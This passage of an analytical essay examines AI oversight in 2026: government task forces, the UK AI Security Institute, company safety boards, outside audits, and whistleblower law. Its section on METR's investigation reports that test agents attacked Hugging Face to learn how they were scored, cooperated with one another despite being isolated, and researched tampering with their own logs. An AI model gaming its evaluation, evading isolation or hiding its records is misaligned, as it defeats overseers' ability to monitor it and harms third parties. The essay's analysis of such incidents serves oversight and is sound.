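Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October. Its name comes from his preferred term for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

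Michael has to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and safeguard bypasses. This could fix one weakness of the June episode, since a finding like Amazon's would go to people whose job is to assess it, regardless of whom the chief executive phoned. The force's leaders have told companies that they will not accept late notice. But according to a White House account, the force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

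The force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use research, and "model control and accountability". In early November the White House told the Associated Press only that Trump had commissioned it.

David Sacks joined the council after leaving his White House post. He phoned Trump in May about the executive order and publicly defended the June restrictions. Because he has already taken a public position on whether the government handled Anthropic well, he should stand aside if the report examines that case, though he can still advise on AI. As an outside committee, the council would normally have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balance and openness, which do not apply to a task force made up only of officials.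 The council's report could therefore be the more open half of the project, especially if members include their own probabilities and any dissents.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the new AI task force to let AI companies regulate themselves through a joint organisation, as American stockbrokers do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge their own results. He proposes that a national laboratory, such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre help decide what to measure. Hospitals, banks and public-interest groups would also advise, and could complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. The brokers' organisation is hard for a few firms to control because it has public-interest directors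 and thousands of members. An AI organisation that began with six members would need outsiders involved from the start.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers' published safety reports offer some evidence of its skill. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have passed on its findings in secret, but the difference is consistent with the gap between the two budgets.

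The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so test results can reach the head of government without passing through several departments. That did not happen in Washington on 12 June. But a prime minister who hears about the institute's findings from one of its leaders may not learn what its critics think of them, and an adviser who helps shape a policy may be slower to report results that count against it. A simple precaution would be to have a scientist from outside the institute comment on its most important assessments before the prime minister acts on them.

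Britain also depends on American permission to study American models. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the June order covered all foreign nationals and, as written, made no exception for an ally's government testers. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. The institute's advice on American models will be less useful if its scientists can lose access to them in an afternoon.

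A House of Commons committee addressed independent verification and whistleblower protection in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026. Both are directly relevant to what went wrong in June. Independent verification means someone other than the developer confirms its safety claims. The British institute already does some of this, but only for companies that choose to give it access. A legal duty to cooperate would remove that choice for companies subject to British law, though a developer could respond by delaying or cancelling its British launch.

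Whistleblowers can tell officials about tests that a company never showed to its verifiers. Government testers may need protection as much as company staff do. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press withheld their names to spare current staff from repercussions, which suggests that people at the American centre did not feel free to object openly. A protected route to Congress, or in Britain to a select committee, would give such staff an alternative to leaking. Their reports would still need checking, since insiders can also misread a test, as critics say Amazon did. British ministers normally reply to a committee within two months, but they do not have to accept its recommendations.

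### Separating the people who build from the people who watch rivals

Estimates of how far behind China is affect almost every decision about American models. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick said that openly available Chinese models were only months behind, and concluded that defenders urgently needed Fable back. Khanna wrote that China might be three to six months behind, and concluded that CAISI needed a permanent director. Companies can use the same estimate to argue against any delay.

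One proposal is therefore to separate the people who assess rivals' progress from those who build the models. An engineer at an American laboratory may sincerely believe that a Chinese competitor is close, but her employer also benefits when ministers believe it. The Team B affair of 1976 showed how people with a settled view of a rival can turn thin evidence into an alarming estimate. A separate group could test Chinese models directly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and record its forecasts so that it is easy to check later whether, for example, a rival caught up within six months as predicted.

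The separation should not stop assessors from consulting builders, who know best how much computing power a model needs or whether a company has copied someone else's work. Builders could give evidence without writing the estimate. The new American arrangement comes close to the opposite of this separation. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the agencies that judge how fast foreign rivals are advancing, and as Trump's AI czar he must also keep the United States ahead of them. He may well do both jobs honestly, but an analyst who thinks China is further behind than the White House believes now has to tell the official responsible for keeping the United States ahead.

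## Advisers inside AI companies, and outside reviewers

Company staff have usually judged the dangers of a frontier model long before a government tester sees it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have internal advisers on catastrophic risk and someone above them who can overrule them.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership accept or reject those recommendations, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

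The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on certain conditions. It is now a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, and its only duty is to the nonprofit's mission. The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

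Kolter is one of two nonprofit directors, out of 11, who do not also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The other is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, two months before he warned of an AI takeover within three years. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Without staff, they depend on summaries from the people they oversee. Warnings may not reach them, as happened at NASA, where the officials who could have stopped Challenger's launch never heard the engineers' objection.

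Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer applies the company's safety policy and normally decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder with a stake in the company. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no such stake, and they can appoint a majority of the board. But Anthropic needs the trust's approval only for some releases, including those it justifies partly by the risks other companies have already created. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which left the officer with less to enforce.

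Google DeepMind relies on councils of company insiders, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, to review test results and plans for handling dangerous capabilities. It has no separate body of outsiders with power like that of OpenAI's committee.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal advisers | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and safety teams | Review councils |
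| Who normally decides | Executives | Chief executive and the officer | Executives and councils |
| Check from outside management | Board committee can delay a release | Board and trust must approve some releases | No separate safety body |
| Independence of that check | Two of 11 nonprofit directors are not on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake | None |

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest power to delay releases and Anthropic has the most independent overseers. None of the three companies seems to have published a signed dissent from an internal adviser about a release, so outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation was unanimous or barely passed.

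Rules about releases also miss dangers that arise in testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in a test, and most of them used a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the company did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company paused some tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time.

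Other changes in 2026 are hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company held the model back in September. The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a valuable product, but several companies were under public pressure to slow down, so the advisers may not have been decisive.

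In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down copy of the older framework. OpenAI could fairly answer that companies promise less when a broken promise can lead to a fine, and that the older framework still applies. However, only the newer framework's weaker promises are legally enforceable.

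### What a resignation reveals

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports. The delay to Astra gives some support to the claim about slowing down.

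The number of resignations is weak evidence by itself of how unhappy staff are. If a company employs 200 people on safety and a tenth leave even in a good year, that is 20 departures. A few of those people will probably be angry, and newspapers will report on them. A sudden rise in the resignation rate would be stronger evidence, but companies don't publish the rate. Unhappy staff may also keep quiet because they have salaries and unvested shares to lose.

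What the person knew matters more. Robinson was in a good position to see how OpenAI turned test results into public reports, so a claim that a particular report left out a particular test would deserve an investigation, but "broken" is too vague to check. Coxon's willingness to give up a job at a leading company is evidence that the forecast of extinction is sincere, but sincere people can be badly calibrated.

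On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further and urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. People who leave deprive a company of their skills and of the reassurance their presence gives customers and regulators, and they can then advise governments without a conflict of interest. Someone who stays may spend years making a dangerous project look responsible, and may gradually accept risks that once alarmed them, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals.

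The case for staying at an AI company is that somebody will give the advice anyway. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety staff think it is moving too fast. If 30 of them leave, the share who think so falls from 40% to 14%, and executives hear less disagreement about the next model. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's faults may be the first to leave it, although the threat of leaving can also make managers listen.

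Which effect is larger depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release, or who would notice a missing test, probably does more good by staying. Someone whose warnings executives have repeatedly ignored gives up much less by leaving. Bengio's advice seems too general, though it would be sensible for safety staff to decide in advance what would make them leave. They could tell a colleague or write it down, because it is easy to change such a condition later.

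### Choosing and paying the outside reviewer

Outside reviewers can speak freely without having to resign, but they depend on the company for access. The company usually decides whom to invite, what they may see and what they may publish. It can also look for a lenient reviewer. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of approving a bad safeguard, and their errors are independent, a company that consults all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval. If it publishes only the approval, readers will think the evidence for the safeguard is far better than it is.

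*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed rules to prevent this. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in the company, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted one.

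Disclosing shares is the weakest of these safeguards if auditors then carry on as before, as the coin-jar experiment suggests. Banning auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit would be safer, as it would be for the EU panel. Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback because few people understand frontier models, and a year's gap could keep the best-informed engineers out of auditing while their knowledge is current.

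The proposal also defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor had to trust the company. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026. The second requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Audit conclusions would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed.

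Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could benefit if audits became compulsory. The harder problem is that a company that pays its auditor can hire a different one the next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to please it. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives. A levy on all developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would remove much of this pressure, but the body would need enough expertise to choose well.

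AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. When a company says an evaluation met AEF-1, readers learn something about how the evaluators worked, but not whether the model is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommended legal protection for good-faith outside researchers, modelled on the protection for people who look for security flaws. Researchers could then study released models without an invitation, but they would still need the company's help to study unreleased ones.

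AI companies have begun to give outside reviewers some access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has run pilot assessments with five developers. Four of them contributed their most capable internal models to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover the right subjects, including disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but the pilot is voluntary and still OpenAI's own.

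### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review of an AI incident so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the attack on Hugging Face. The parties agreed terms on 29 July, and the report appeared on 26 August. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The reviewers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

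The terms limited the work to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Six of the questions were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR therefore couldn't settle the later argument between the UN panel and its critics over how much to blame training and how much the company's security.

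OpenAI first gave METR's reviewers about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR complained that the set was incomplete, so OpenAI invited the team back to study a much broader one. To test how complete the final set of about 1,300 records was, METR took 100 random messages that agents had exchanged and tried to trace each to its sender. It estimated that the agents in its records had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check a company's evidence without taking its word that nothing is missing.

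METR found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had cooperated on a large scale, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. On the question of concealment, it reported that agents had researched ways to tamper with their own records, with small trials of this in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

METR stated its uncertainty mostly in words. For example, it said it could not "rule out" that other models had played a small part, and it gave no probabilities for its main conclusions. It was much more specific about the weaknesses in its evidence. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to do much of the reading. Sol made mistakes and often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would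 have detected them. Having a different company's model read a sample of the records would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement, so METR stated on the first page that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This way, readers know whether the reviewers think the missing material matters. Other reviewers could easily include a similar statement.

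METR also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. Refusing payment therefore doesn't make a reviewer fully independent, because a reviewer who offends one company may lose access to all of them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day. OpenAI had drawn on METR's work in writing it, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

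### Two weeks with the lattice results

The second rapid review concerned mathematics. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shared new results about lattice cryptography with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Lattice methods are a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers, and the American standards ML-KEM (for exchanging secret keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures) rely on them. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later.

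How the group came together is less clear. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and then said it was independent and not an Anthropic group. Otto found no explanation of how the group picks incidents to review, and no sign that it has formal authority. CIRG's website lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. The site gives their affiliations but no declarations of interests.

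The panel's members are well qualified. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the members, helped design both standards. He is among the people best able to judge an attack on them, but he also has a professional stake in whether they hold up. A panel chosen only from people without such ties would have known much less about lattices. The panel could have adequately addressed this conflict by naming the designers in its statement and saying whether they helped write the part on the standards.

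The reviewers had an advantage over METR because they could see the complete results and a computer had checked the proofs, so they could concentrate on what the results meant. They concluded that Anthropic had found a quantum attack whose difficulty grows much less than that of earlier ones as the underlying problem gets larger, but that it is vastly slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use.

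A result can be harmless today and still be a reason to worry about improvements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, where n measures the size of the problem, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ n)². At n = 256, the size in the standards, the old attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. The new attack becomes faster only when n reaches several thousand. But if someone reduced the 20 to 1, the new attack would need only 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256, far fewer than the old one.

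CIRG explained this distinction well. It said that, on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. It also expected the attack to improve soon, and said the key question was whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break, but it gave no probability that they would. An estimate of the chance that someone finds an easier way to break ML-KEM within five years would have helped a minister plan and let others later judge the group's accuracy.

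It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and developing alternatives. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried to break them. Anthropic had said it found no better attack using ordinary computers, but that is reassuring only if it searched thoroughly, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

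Companies won't always allow this kind of review. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography that protects the internet now. They had told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. Secrecy is easier to defend here because publishing the details could help attackers. Separate findings by two laboratories are also stronger evidence of a real problem than a finding by one. But the companies say there is no immediate threat, and the public has to trust them and the government on that. A few outside cryptographers could check the claim under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusion.

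### What employees can tell the authorities

Outside reviewers know only what they are allowed to see, so they may need an employee to tell them what is missing. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

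Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act doesn't protect contractors, or employees who go to a newspaper. An engineer outside the safety teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

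European law covers more people. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go to the authorities without first reporting internally, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so someone who warns that a lawful release is dangerous may have no protection.

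This is why the wording of a company's own framework matters. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees the company break a promise in it can report a definite breach. If the company promised only that it "may" consult outside experts, an employee who learns that it consulted nobody has no breach to report. The Commons committee's November report also discussed whistleblower protection in Britain, and any British law will have the same weakness if it lets companies write the promises it enforces.
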